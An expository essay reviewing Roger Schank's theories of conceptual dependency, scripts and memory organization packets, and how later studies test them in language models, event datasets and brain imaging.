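# Roger Schank's scripts and story understanding, reconsidered in the era of large language models

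## What Schank said understanding requires, and how his programs worked

Roger Schank (1946–2023) was an American researcher in artificial intelligence and cognitive science who held that a machine can understand a story only if it has organised knowledge of everyday life. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*, he taught at Stanford from 1968, at Yale from 1974 and at Northwestern from 1989, and co-founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977. At Yale he worked with the psychologist Robert Abelson and a group of doctoral students, who wrote out such knowledge by hand and built programs that used it to read short stories. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, now answer questions about similar stories, although nobody wrote out knowledge of everyday life for them in the way Schank's group did. This reopens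 the question of which parts of his theory were right.

Schank wanted to explain how people understand stories, which leave out most of what happens in them. Suppose a story says only that a man goes into a restaurant, orders the lobster, pays and leaves. Nearly everyone will say that he ate, though no sentence mentions eating. Most people will also assume that he sat down, that a waiter took the order to a cook, who prepared the lobster, and that the waiter brought it to the table. None of this follows from grammar or logic. In *Language and Memory*, a review of his first ten years of work, Schank (1980) argued that a listener who hears only that someone has entered a restaurant cannot infer the links to ordering and paying bit by bit. Speakers skip those links because they assume that the listener already knows them.

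The best-known program to come out of this work, the Script Applier Mechanism (SAM), could infer events that a story left out. Given a story in which John orders a lobster, leaves a large tip and goes, SAM produced the summary that John went to a restaurant and ate a lobster.

### Conceptual dependency

Before he could deal with stories, Schank needed a way to write down the meaning of a single sentence. He came to this problem from machine translation. He reasoned that because people translate easily between languages and don't think in any of them, the mind must represent meaning in a form that doesn't depend on language. He admitted that his only psychological evidence for this was his own intuition.

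Schank built a notation called conceptual dependency on this idea. Lytinen (1992), in *Conceptual Dependency and Its Descendants*, traces it to two assumptions, that sentences with the same meaning should get the same representation, whatever their words, and that the representation should make explicit what a sentence only implies.

Its main building blocks are about eleven primitive acts. PTRANS is a change of an object's place, ATRANS a transfer of possession or control, INGEST the taking in of food, air or drink. Each act has slots for the things involved. "John gave Mary a book" becomes:

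> ATRANS — actor: John; object: book; from: John; to: Mary

The notation puts John in two slots to make explicit that whoever gives a book away presumably had it first. "Mary received a book from John" would be represented the same way. Schank found that an act of transfer also handled the partly overlapping meanings of "take", "buy" and "sell", which had previously required elaborate rules to convert one into another.

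The primitives simplify inference. From any PTRANS, a program can conclude that the object was at the starting point before and is at the destination afterwards, so one rule covers flying, driving, walking and falling. Schank even said that a primitive act meant nothing in the system apart from the inferences it led to. His group cared less about whether the list of acts was ultimately correct than about whether a roomful of students could use it to write compatible programs. The eleven acts were therefore partly a working convenience, but the idea of a language-free meaning behind them was a serious claim about the mind. In 1992 Lytinen reported that no one seemed to believe any longer that such a small set covers the conceptual base of all natural languages.

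### Scripts

Primitive acts produced far too many inferences. Schank's student Rieger wrote a program called MEMORY that applied its inference rules to every new sentence with no particular aim. Lytinen gives the example of a man who picks up a menu and then decides on the fish. The man might have picked it up to read it, to swat a fly or to find his fork. MEMORY had no rule that made reading the menu more likely than the other reasons, so the number of possible explanations grew explosively as it tried to connect one sentence to the next.

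Schank and Abelson introduced the script in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) to account for knowledge about everyday situations. A script is a stored sequence of the events expected in such a situation, and Schank later described it as a prepackaged sequence of causal chains. The coffee-shop version of the restaurant script in their 1977 book, *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, has props (tables, menu, food, check, money) and roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner). Its starting conditions are that the customer is hungry and has money. At the end, the owner has more money, and the customer has less, is no longer hungry, and may or may not be pleased.

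The scenes of entering, ordering, eating, paying and leaving come between those two states. Each scene consists of primitive acts. To enter, the customer goes into the restaurant (PTRANS), looks at the tables (ATTEND), decides where to sit (MBUILD), walks to a table (PTRANS) and sits down (MOVE). Causal links join the events. In Schank's scheme, a physical act can only result in a state, and only a state can enable a further act. For example, walking to the table results in being at the table, which enables sitting down.

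Scripts also branch. If the kitchen has run out of the dish, the waiter returns to tell the customer, who either orders again or leaves without paying. Fast-food restaurants need another version of the script, in which the customer pays before sitting down. With these scripts stored, the program can easily answer the question about the lobster. "Ordered" and "paid" match two events on the ordinary path, and the program copies the events between them, including an INGEST with the man as actor and the lobster as object.

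### SAM reads about a car accident

Richard Cullingford built SAM at Yale in the 1970s and described it in his doctoral thesis. Macbeth, Zhang and Badhan rebuilt the program from the detailed logs in that thesis (*Script-based Inferences in an Image Schema Story Understander*, 2025). They left the older mechanism much the same but replaced Schank's primitive acts with image schemas, which are patterns that cognitive linguists trace to bodily experience, such as containment, support, or movement along a path. A PTRANS became a movement from a source along a path to a goal, and a PROPEL, the application of force to an object, became a Force schema.

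In the three-sentence test story, a car swerves off the road and hits a tree, and an ambulance takes the driver to the hospital. The script has six patterns, each with a list of the patterns expected soon after it.

| Pattern | Event | Predicted next | Matching words in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA1 | A vehicle is moving | CRA2, CRA3 | none |
| CRA2 | A road supports the vehicle | CRA3 | none |
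| CRA3 | The vehicle leaves the road | CRA4 | "A car swerved off the road" |
| CRA4 | The vehicle strikes an obstacle | TRE1, TRE2 | "It hit a tree" |
| TRE1 | An ambulance contains the injured | TRE2 | "in an ambulance" |
| TRE2 | The injured travel to a hospital | none | "The driver went to the hospital" |

First a conceptual analyser turns the opening sentence into a structure without English syntax. This structure represents a movement in which the car is both actor and object, because it moves itself, and the road is the starting point. The program then compares the structure with the patterns in the script, working down a search list that begins in causal order. The patterns contain variables in place of particular things. The pattern CRA3 has one variable for the vehicle and one for whatever it travels on, such as a road, a railway track or a shipping channel. When CRA3 matches, the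 program binds the first variable to the car and the second to the road.

A pattern that lacks a slot accepts anything in that slot. CRA1 comes first in the list and has no slot for a starting point, so it should accept the swerving car before CRA3 is tried. Macbeth and colleagues report that the car matches CRA3, but they give no rule for preferring the closer fit.

Each match also moves the patterns it predicts to the front of the search list, so after the swerve the program looks first for a collision. The analyser has identified "it" in the second sentence only as some physical object. When the sentence matches CRA4, "it" fills the place of the vehicle variable, which already stands for the car, so the program resolves the pronoun without a separate rule for pronouns. The tree becomes the obstacle. The third sentence yields two structures in the reverse of the script's order, with the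 hospital before the ambulance. The program can still match both, because the collision has already moved their patterns to the front.

The program then fills the gaps in the story by copying out all six patterns, with values in place of the variables, whether or not anything in the story matched them. A generator called BABEL, which Neil Goldman wrote in the 1970s, turns the result into English. The summary begins with two facts that are not in the story, "A car was moving and the road supported the car", and goes on to mention the tree and the hospital.

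Both facts are true, and both are there because somebody typed them into the script. Taken literally, the rule of copying out every pattern would also add an ambulance to a story that ended with the car hitting the tree. The final representation also oddly makes the driver both the actor and the object of the trip to the hospital, which in this notation should mean that he took himself there. Macbeth and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the actor slot and leave it to further research.

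Their demonstration is much simpler than the original because it has only one script, which is already active before the program reads the first sentence. Cullingford's program had scripts for car accidents, train wrecks, oil spills and diplomatic meetings, among others, and had to decide which one fit a newspaper story. His accident script had separate parts for the crash, the treatment of the victims and the investigation, and the program checked that each candidate for a role was the right kind of thing to fill it. The rebuild is good evidence of how a script fills gaps once a program has the right one, but not of how to find the right one, which a reader with hundreds of scripts would have to do first.

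### Few subjects, and much handwork

Bower, Black and Turner (1979) describe Schank and Abelson's proposal that each person acquires hundreds of these stereotypes, from riding a bus to asking for directions. An early version of SAM had three full scripts, for buses, subways and restaurants, and the restaurant script alone ran to about 64,000 characters of text.

In his retrospective paper *Where's the AI?* (1991), Schank admitted that SAM was slow and cumbersome and could read only a few stories in a few domains. Its successor FRUMP, which Gerald DeJong built in 1978, was designed to extract the gist of a news story. It drew fewer inferences than SAM and so ran much faster. Schank reported that FRUMP covered roughly fifty domains and succeeded on about 75 per cent of the stories within them. Schank, who was DeJong's supervisor, gave these round numbers thirteen years later, and the success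 rate excludes stories on other subjects, for which FRUMP had no script.

A branch of the US Defense Department wanted to use FRUMP for a real task, so the laboratory hired people to code more knowledge into it. After a year of this, the program was only slightly more robust. Schank's company later sold a program called ATRANS, named after the primitive act, which read messages about international money transfers between banks. Covering that one narrow subject took about thirty person-years, in addition to the work already done on SAM and FRUMP. Philosophers, most notably John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, had deeper objections to such programs, but the amount of hand-coding was enough to stop the programs from spreading.

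Schank and Abelson never expected scripts to cover everything. Their 1975 paper paired them with plans, which were meant to account for general knowledge about novel situations. Lytinen works through an example from this part of the theory, in which Willa is hungry and picks up the Michelin guide. Looking up a restaurant in a guidebook is too uncommon to warrant a script, but a program can still connect the two events if it knows how people pursue goals. Willa's goal is to satisfy her hunger, which a restaurant would do. Schank and Abelson's general plan for using anything is to find out where it is, get to it, gain control of it, prepare it, and use it. Willa does not yet know where a restaurant is, the guide would tell her, and she must get hold of the guide to use it. Robert Wilensky wrote a program that understood stories by tracking goals and plans in this way, and James Meehan's TALE-SPIN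 used similar methods to generate stories.

Plans extended the theory to events that nobody had scripted, but they did not reduce the manual work, since someone still had to write down the goals, the plans and the facts about guidebooks.

### From scripts to memory organization packets

An experiment on human memory, more than the effort of writing scripts, made Schank give up the fixed script. Bower and his colleagues gave people stories about visits to the doctor and the dentist, some of which left out the waiting room or the check-out. Afterwards the readers had trouble recalling which scenes they had read. Script theory predicts that mistake, because a reader who stores a story as "restaurant script, John, lobster" will rebuild the standard events whether or not the text contained them. But people also confused the doctor stories with the dentist stories, which should not happen if the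 mind keeps separate scripts for the doctor and the dentist.

Schank considered fixing the problem with a general script for visits to health professionals, but rejected the idea. He had always thought of scripts as rooted in particular experience, and this one would be an abstraction. Waiting rooms at accountants' offices are also much the same, so a confusion involving them would require an even more general script. He concluded that memory does not store a dentist script as a ready-made list of events. People assemble the script when they need it, out of smaller pieces that many situations share.

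He called the pieces memory organization packets, or MOPs, and listed five for a visit to the doctor. One covers visits to professional offices in general and includes the waiting room. Another covers contracts and includes the bill and the knowledge that a patient who does not pay may end up in court. The other three cover finding a professional, using a service and fixing a problem. The doctor script itself contains only what doctors alone do. After the visit, the pieces are stored separately. Whatever happened in the waiting room goes into memory with other waiting rooms, which is why people later forget whose waiting room it was.

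Sharing scenes also helps with learning. Lytinen points out that under the old theory, a program that learned to be polite to waiters could not apply the lesson in a department store, because the two ordering scenes were not connected. With a shared scene for ordering, it would need to learn the lesson only once.

A MOP changes with use, unlike a script in SAM. Schank's example is Legal Seafood, a Boston restaurant where customers paid before they ate. A customer's first visit leaves a memory attached to the point where events departed from the usual order. When another restaurant asks for payment early, the customer remembers Legal Seafood and uses the whole earlier visit to predict what will happen. After enough such visits, the separate memories merge into a new standard scene, and the customer no longer recalls them individually. On this account, understanding means finding the closest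 earlier experience, using the expectations that come with it, and storing the new case in terms of the old.

Schank supported this mostly with remindings that he and his acquaintances had noticed in themselves. He thought they happened because readers cannot help passing through old memories while taking in something new. Lytinen describes how Colleen Seifert and her colleagues tested the related idea that two stories with the same abstract theme, such as closing the barn door after the horse has gone, become linked in a reader's memory. They found no significant effect when people read normally. When they told people to think about the theme, answering a question about one story sped up answers about the other. These results are consistent with reminding being a strategy readers can use, but they weaken the case that it happens automatically in all reading.

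By 1991 Schank had made learning part of his definition of intelligence. In *Where's the AI?* he wrote that a system that does not change as a result of its experiences does not look smart, and he accepted that by this standard nobody, himself included, had yet produced any artificial intelligence. He also thought size mattered. Anyone could imitate a program that handles 31 sentences by pairing 31 strings with 31 responses, so a small demonstration proves little unless the theory or algorithm behind it is likely to scale up. He rejected what he called the magic-bullet view, in which a machine makes efficient connections without explicitly representing anything and intelligence emerges as a by-product. He suspected some connectionists, the researchers then working on neural networks, of holding this view. He thought people had to work out how to represent the knowledge a machine needed.

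### The five claims

Schank's writings thus contain five claims, which can be true or false independently of one another.

- World knowledge: understanding a story takes a large store of facts about everyday life that the text does not state, or, as Schank put it in *Language and Memory*, "a memory full of facts about the world".
- Scripts: people hold their knowledge of familiar situations as stored sequences of events with roles, props and causal links, which is the position of Schank and Abelson in 1975 and of their 1977 book, and which Schank himself revised in 1980.
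- Primitives: the mind holds meaning in a language-free form, which a small set of primitive acts can express, as Schank proposed in his conceptual dependency papers of the early 1970s.
- Expectation: to understand is to predict what should come next and to fit the input to the prediction, an idea that Schank in 1980 traced from his earliest sentence analysers through scripts to MOPs.
- Changing memory: a system that understands must alter its memory with each experience and use the result on the next one, which is the argument for MOPs in *Language and Memory* and the test of intelligence that Schank set in *Where's the AI?*

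## Experiments on script knowledge and story comprehension in language models

Researchers could inspect SAM's restaurant script line by line. Language models have no such hand-written script, so researchers have to look for script knowledge in the models' behaviour: the routines they write out, the words they predict, and their answers to questions about stories. The results depend heavily on the year of the experiment, because the models have improved so fast.

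### Early probes

Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, prompted GPT-2, BART and T5 to list the steps of everyday activities. All three models date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards. BART and T5 produced nothing usable with any of 16 phrasings of the request. GPT-2 wrote lists, but most were bad. One has the cake put on the table at step three, before it goes in the oven at step six. Another repeats the step "add in your flour and mix by hand" so that it appears five times.

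Sancheti and Rudinger then gave the models extra training on DeScript, a collection of 100 descriptions of each of 40 activities, written by members of the public. They always held back five activities for testing, so no model was tested on an activity from its extra training. They scored the lists with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a text shares with human versions. GPT-2 scored between 3 and 6 without the extra training, depending on the phrasing, and 31 or 32 with it. Deleting irrelevant and repeated steps and reordering the rest added two or three points.

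A copy of GPT-2 trained only on the DeScript lists scored between 14 and 19, so roughly half of the 32 points came from learning what such a list looks like. The other half came from OpenAI's original training of GPT-2 on ordinary text, which had therefore taught the model something about routines.

BLEU is a weak measure, though, since Sancheti and Rudinger found no significant correlation between it and their own ratings. When they read the improved system's lists for 14 further activities, they judged 77 per cent of the steps relevant and 83 per cent of neighbouring pairs correctly ordered. For "surf the internet", GPT-2 listed getting in the car, driving to the beach and renting a surfboard. For buying from a vending machine, it described a visit to a shop. In both cases GPT-2 used the wrong script, giving reasonable steps for a different activity. This problem of selecting a script doesn't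 arise in a program that has only one.

*Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested separate parts of script knowledge in BERT, a Google model from 2018. Given the right steps for an activity, BERT put them in order with a score of 64 out of 100, and extra training did not raise the score. When it had to pick those steps out of a large mixed pool, it scored about 1, or about 40 after extra training. Jin and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned the order of events but very little about which events belong together.

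Neither number is easy to interpret. A random order would also earn some credit, but Jin and colleagues don't report how much. In the picking task, BERT had to fill a blank between the activity and the step with "include" or "except", a format unlike most of its training text. They suspect that this mismatch lowered the score. A low score in these early studies may only mean that researchers had not yet found a good way to question the model.

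### The missing cake decorations

One way around the problem of asking is to give the model a story and measure how strongly it expects each word. The usual measure is surprisal:

> surprisal(word) = −log P(word | the story so far)

P is the probability the model assigns to the word before the word appears. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of about one in a thousand has a surprisal of 10. People tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly, so researchers can compare models with readers on the same text. Surprisal also suits Schank's claim about expectation because it measures how far the input departs from the prediction.

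Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, compared language models with humans using 21 short stories about routines. In each story, an early event makes a later one possible. In one, a baker gets cake decorations and, several steps later, adds star-shaped sprinkles. On average, 74 words separate the two events. Each story has three versions, which state the early event, negate it (no decorations are available), or leave it out.

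Script theory predicts that readers will have trouble with the sprinkles if the story has ruled out decorations, but not if it simply hasn't mentioned them, because then readers can fill in the missing step themselves.

Hong and colleagues recruited 251 native English speakers, who each read three stories one passage at a time. They spent about 23 per cent longer on the later event when the story negated its cause than when the story stated it. When the story omitted the cause, their reading times did not differ reliably from those for the stated cause. With this much data, the experiment could have missed a slowdown of up to about 15 per cent, so it does not prove that readers supply a missing cause without taking extra time. It does show that an omission slows readers less than a contradiction does.

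Hong and colleagues then measured the average surprisal of the same words in 24 models. The table shows the differences between versions for the readers and for four of these models. A positive number means the version named first was harder, and an asterisk marks a statistically reliable difference.

| | Negated vs stated | Negated vs omitted | Omitted vs stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers (log reading time) | 0.21* | 0.17* | 0.04 |
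| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.59* | 0.08 | 0.52* |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 0.21* | −0.15 | 0.36* |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.22* | −0.15 | 0.37* |
| GPT-3 (curie) | 0.23* | −0.23* | 0.46* |

The first row gives reading times and the others give surprisal, so only the signs can be compared between readers and models. In the left-hand column, several of the larger models registered the contradiction, but GPT-2 and the other small models did not. Hong and colleagues ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they say that only text-davinci-003 would clearly pass under a stricter standard. That model also did well on a larger set of stories with contradictions.

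The middle column tests script knowledge, and no model passed. Sprinkles were not reliably less surprising after an omission than after a negation for any of the seven models that had reliably registered contradictions. For curie, the smaller GPT-3 model, they were even more surprising after an omission. Hong and colleagues suggest that related words explain this result. The negated version contains the phrase "cake decorations", which makes sprinkles more probable even though the sentence denies that there are any. They concluded that the models failed to use script knowledge effectively when predicting words.

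The right-hand column does not support so strong a conclusion. A baker who has fetched decorations will probably use them, whereas a story that never mentions decorations may well end with plain icing. A good predictor should therefore give sprinkles a lower probability in the omitted version than in the stated one. The measure also depends on very few words. GPT-3 gave "added" a probability of 0.09 after the stated cause, 0.02 after the omitted one and 0.01 after the negated one. After "star", the rest of "star-shaped sprinkles" was almost certain in every version. A model could give decorating in general a high probability and still give this wording a low one.

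The comparison between omission and negation is fairer, and the models' failure there counts against them. But the experiment used only 21 stories, and text-davinci-003 leaned slightly in the human direction. Hong and colleagues could not include GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface gave no access to its word probabilities. Their experiment is better evidence for Schank's account of human readers than for any conclusion about current models.

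### Changing one fact in a routine

Script knowledge should also be connected to other knowledge. Someone who learns that a country no longer requires a visa will drop the visa application from their travel plans without being told to. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested in *SCEDIT* whether language models update plans in the same way when researchers change a single fact.

Li and colleagues made up changes to facts, including one in which the Panamera, a Porsche car, becomes a Ford. The edited model then gets a practical question that depends on the manufacturer, such as how to book maintenance for a Panamera. They had GPT-4 write instructions that used the old fact, and cut them off just before the old answer appeared. They checked whether the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one at that point. They also tested neighbouring facts that should stay the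 same, such as Porsche being the manufacturer of its other cars.

These are the percentages of successful answers for Llama 3, the newest of the three models they edited:

| Method | New fact, asked directly | New fact, within instructions | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 | 9 | 93 |
| Ordinary retraining on the fact | 100 | 99 | 8 |
| ROME | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| MEMIT | 99 | 59 | 92 |
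| New fact placed in the prompt | 92 | 77 | 56 |

ROME finds the weights that drive a factual answer and changes them directly. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. Ordinary retraining makes the model give the new answer almost everywhere, as the last column shows, although its results in the other columns look excellent.

The instructions changed only partly to match the new fact. Choosing between two words is also easier than writing full instructions. When Llama 3 wrote full instructions, GPT-4 rated their agreement with the new fact on a seven-point scale. The unedited model scored 2.5, ROME 4.3 and the prompt method 4.4.

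Poor editing tools could explain some of this, because a crude change to the weights may miss places where the model uses the fact. But they cannot explain the prompt method's score, since that method leaves the weights alone and states the new fact in the prompt. Llama 3 evidently had trouble applying a fact throughout a list of steps even when the prompt included it. However, Li and colleagues used a version with only eight billion parameters, and they edited no model with more than ten billion.

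### Stories that depart from the usual

In a routine, the usual outcome is nearly always the right one, so a model can do well by guessing it. To see what happens when the wording suggests a different outcome, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, varied the form of one verb. "Lena ran down the stairs" presents the run as complete, while "Lena was running down the stairs" presents it as still under way. They tested seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on both versions of 16 short narratives that linguists had already given to people. They used 30 variants of each prompt so that the results would not depend on one phrasing.

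After "ran", the models accepted the statement that Lena was downstairs 88 per cent of the time, the same rate as people. After "was running", they accepted that she was not downstairs only 18 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for people. Accuracy for unfinished events stayed low when the models saw the sentence without the rest of the story. The human figure is a better standard than the official answer, because "was running" strictly leaves open where Lena ended up, and many people evidently read it that way.

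The models mostly gave the usual outcome, since people in stories who run down the stairs generally reach the bottom. Readers make the same kind of inference when they conclude that the man in the restaurant ate his lobster, but here the models made it despite a verb form that should have blocked it. SAM had a cruder version of this fault, because its rule for filling gaps would have added an ambulance whether or not one came.

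De Langis and colleagues also tested how models infer causes. In one story, Rob does the dishes, Alisha arranges flowers in a special vase, and some sentences later there is a loud noise. People blamed the dishes more often when the story said Rob "was washing" them than when it said he "washed" them. The models did too, but most blamed the unfinished washing-up less often than people did. The larger models came closer to the human pattern. About a third of people blamed the dishes even when Rob had finished, and the models did so much less often. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as the models lacking people's flexibility in making a story cohere. The models' answers could also be more reasonable, since a finished job is a poor explanation for a later noise.

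### Current models on simple questions

By late 2026, the leading models rarely failed simple questions on a single try. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer easily, in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly.

The questions were harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong in four attempts. The models are also unlikely to have scored highly by memorising answers, because the questions were new and Google has kept most of them private.

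Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency by counting how often a model got all four variants in a family right on all four tries, or 16 correct answers out of 16. Consistency was lower, with the top five models achieving this for 86 per cent of families on average. A model with 97 per cent accuracy would manage only about 61 per cent if its mistakes were random. The top models' mistakes must therefore cluster in certain families, which suggests specific weaknesses more than a general tendency to err.

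Most of those weaknesses involve pictures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 questions include an image and 228 are text only. Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. If that proportion holds for the five best models, they failed no more than about 1 to 3 per cent of single attempts at the text questions. Extra reasoning time also helped much more with text than with images.

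The exam is only indirect evidence about story comprehension. Just 16 of its questions are about common sense and everyday physics, and another eight are about causes and hypothetical cases. Many of the text questions involve manipulating symbols or obeying awkward instructions. None of this tests whether a model can follow a plot through a novel. But the exam makes it hard to argue from the failures of GPT-2 or GPT-3 that language models lack everyday knowledge.

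### The same answer from different kinds of memory

A correct answer to a new question shows that the necessary knowledge is available to the model, but not what form that knowledge takes. SAM answers the question about the lobster from an explicit script. A language model that gives the same answer might contain something like that script, or it might combine smaller pieces that many situations share, as Schank's memory organization packets do. It might also draw on many associations between words, without any unit that corresponds to a restaurant visit.

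Behaviour can sometimes distinguish between such possibilities, if they lead to different mistakes. Bower and his colleagues learned about the form of human memory this way, when their readers confused visits to the doctor with visits to the dentist. GPT-2's beach example similarly suggests that the word "surf" had more influence than the situation. The editing experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to a deliberate test, because a change to a shared piece of knowledge ought to appear in every routine that uses it. But when the change fails to appear, the experiment does not show whether the model stores the fact in several places or the editing method missed the right one.

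## The search for Schank's structures in event data and in the brain

Schank's group wrote primitive acts and scripts into its programs by hand. If these structures reflect something real about events or minds, primitive acts should emerge from any large collection of events, and scripts should leave traces in the brains of people following a story. Researchers can also look for the structures in language models, because they can examine the models' internal states as well as their answers.

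### Deriving the primitive acts from data

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) presents a program that searches for the shortest description of a collection of events. The program adds a new basic operation only if this shortens the description of the whole collection, even with the operation's definition included in the length. Balogh reasoned that if Schank's acts are fundamental, such a program should find them without being given them.

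The program receives each event as two lists of facts, one for before and one for after. In "John gave Mary the book", the fact (John, has, book) disappears and (Mary, has, book) appears. The program starts with four all-purpose operators. SET adds a fact, UNSET removes one, CHANGE replaces a value, and MOVE_PROP takes a fact away from one party and attaches it to another. After finding a combination of operators that accounts for each event, the program searches the combinations for repetition. It may then propose a version of an operator with one slot permanently filled, or fuse two operators that often occur together. It keeps a proposal if the savings are positive:

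> savings = n × old cost per use − (cost of definition + n × new cost per use)

Here n is the number of times the program would use the new operator. With MOVE_PROP, John's gift takes 5 units, one for choosing the operator and one for each of its four slots (John, Mary, "has" and the book). A specialised version with "has" built in has only three slots to fill, so it takes 4. Defining it takes another 5 units, one for each slot and one each for the fact it removes and the fact it adds. Five uses save enough units to offset the definition. Over the 110 transfers of possession in Balogh's example, the net saving is 105 units. The new operator does the same job as Schank's ATRANS.

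Balogh's main test used 500 artificial events. Besides ATRANS, the program found counterparts of PTRANS and of MTRANS, Schank's act of passing on information. It also found a counterpart of INGEST, but this was too rare to justify including until Balogh raised the number of events to 2,000. The program treated telling differently from giving, because someone who tells a fact still knows it afterwards. It combined a change of possession with a change of place to represent mailing a book, much as Schank would have.

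The program rediscovered less than this suggests, because Balogh generated the events from templates he had already sorted into categories, most of which were Schank's acts. The facts also came with labels such as "has", "location" and "knows". Because the program specialises its operators by label, it produces one for every common label, and it never had to infer that giving, selling and stealing have something in common. The counterparts of ATRANS, PTRANS and MTRANS appeared in every variation Balogh tried, even with only 50 events, which is what one would expect if the labels largely determined the operators.

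Balogh regards the tests on real data as the critical ones. He took 2,000 events from ATOMIC, for which paid online workers wrote down the likely causes and consequences of everyday events, and 2,000 from GLUCOSE, which contains causal explanations of sentences in short stories. The table shows how often the program used its main operators, in per cent.

| What changes | ATOMIC | GLUCOSE | Nearest primitive act |
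|---|---|---|---|
| What someone wants | 20 | not found | none |
| What someone feels | 18 | 11 | none |
| What someone is like | 18 | not found | none |
| Status | 4 | 56 | none |
| What someone has (gains only) | 8 | 20 | ATRANS |
| What someone knows | 1 | 3 | MTRANS |
| Location | under 1 | 8 | PTRANS |

Schank's acts covered only 9.9 per cent of the ATOMIC events and 31.3 per cent of the GLUCOSE events, while the program's own operators covered all of them. Balogh concluded that events do break down into a few primitives, but that Schank's list of them was incomplete.

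The perfect coverage means little, because the four starting operators can express any change and so already covered everything. The learned operators can only shorten the descriptions, and on ATOMIC they did so by just 2 per cent, from 35.7 to 35.0 bits per event. Balogh also found that operators learned from one dataset describe the other with less than one extra bit per event, which he takes as a sign that they are universal. But the operators learned from GLUCOSE need 35.7 bits per event on ATOMIC, the same as the starting operators.

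The low scores for Schank are also misleading. ATOMIC's contributors answered fixed questions about each event, such as what the person would want next, how they would feel and how others would describe them. Balogh turned the answers into changes labelled "wants", "feels" and "is", so the three most common operators in ATOMIC largely reproduce the questionnaire. One of the events is complimenting someone, which Schank could have represented as an MTRANS, but one of the answers about it is that the person is kind, and being kind is not an act.

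Schank covered this material in other parts of his theory. Hunger and satisfaction are states in the restaurant script, and Willa's wish for a meal belongs to the theory of goals and plans. Balogh's version of Schank's theory was also incomplete. It had seven operators for the eleven acts, and two of those seven appear to be versions of PTRANS.

The real data also support ATRANS less strongly than the artificial events did. The nearest operator the program found there records only that somebody now has something, whereas Schank's ATRANS also requires a giver. Balogh's study shows how much of everyday life lies outside the physical acts, but it tested neither people nor language models, so it does not show that people think in primitives.

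### Scripts in the brain

Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Event Scripts’ Structure Our Personal Memories* (2025) reported that neuroscientists had found "a rich library of neural scripts" by showing people films in a brain scanner. The two main studies of this kind cover eight scripts in total.

*Representation of Real-World Event Schemas during Narrative Perception* (Baldassano, Hasson and Norman, 2018) analysed brain scans of 31 people who followed 16 three-minute stories, eight set in restaurants and eight in airports. Half the stories were film clips, including scenes from *Pulp Fiction* and *Mr. Bean*, and an actor read the other half aloud. Every story went through the four stages of its script. In the restaurant stories, the characters entered, sat down with menus, ordered and ate. Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood, produced a spatial pattern of activity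 for each stage.

In several brain regions, the activity pattern for a stage was more similar between two restaurant stories than between a restaurant story and an airport story. This held even when one story was a film and the other a recording, so shared images or voices cannot explain the similarity. When Baldassano and colleagues used one average pattern per story instead of four, the difference was much weaker and no longer reliable. The regions therefore seem to distinguish the stages of a visit, not just restaurant stories from airport stories.

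Baldassano and colleagues then tried to identify the script of a new story from brain activity alone. They computed typical activity patterns for the four restaurant stages and the four airport stages, leaving out one story of each kind. A program then divided the activity for each left-out story into four consecutive stretches, first to match the restaurant patterns as closely as possible and then to match the airport patterns. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, the correct script gave the better match 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

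A restaurant story differs from an airport story in content as well as order, since one has menus and food and the other has security checks. To test the effect of order separately, Baldassano and colleagues showed 13 other people the same clips in the wrong sequence. The script patterns weakened reliably only in the medial prefrontal cortex. This evidence (p = 0.028) is only moderately strong, given that several regions were tested. The scrambled versions also mixed clips from four stories, so they disrupted the plot as well as the script.

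*Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory* deals with the problem of content more directly. The researchers invented new scripts from rituals, each of which appeared equally often in every script. They still found patterns specific to a script in several of the regions that Baldassano and colleagues had identified. This is better evidence that the brain keeps track of a sequence, because content that belongs to only one script, such as food or aeroplanes, cannot explain the patterns.

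The brain's apparent use of scripts could still be a passive effect of the story, with activity changing whenever the scene does. *Top-down attention shifts behavioral and neural event boundaries in narratives* (De Soares, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 16 stories that each combined two scripts, one for a place and one for a social situation. A couple might get engaged over dinner, for example. The stages of the two scripts began at different sentences. Before some of the stories, the 36 people in the scanner learned four questions about one of the scripts. A listener in the role of a restaurant critic, for instance, had to find out what each person ordered.

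In people who had prepared for the place script, shifts of activity in the medial prefrontal cortex lined up better with the script's stages, although the recording of the story was the same for everyone. In a separate online experiment, 308 people marked where each new part of the story began, and preparing for the place script also made their marks line up better with its stages. Preparing for the social script did not have this effect, but it did improve people's memory for details related to that script. Expectations can thus change how people divide up a story, at least for scripts about places. The experiment does not separate the effect of having a script from the effect of watching for four particular details.

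In *Our Brains Divide the Day Into Chapters*, an article for Columbia University, Shea (2024) wrote that the prefrontal cortex would usually organise a story about a proposal in a restaurant around the proposal. The data are weaker than this claim suggests, because among people given no instructions, the match with the social stages fell just short of the usual threshold for a reliable result (p = 0.084).

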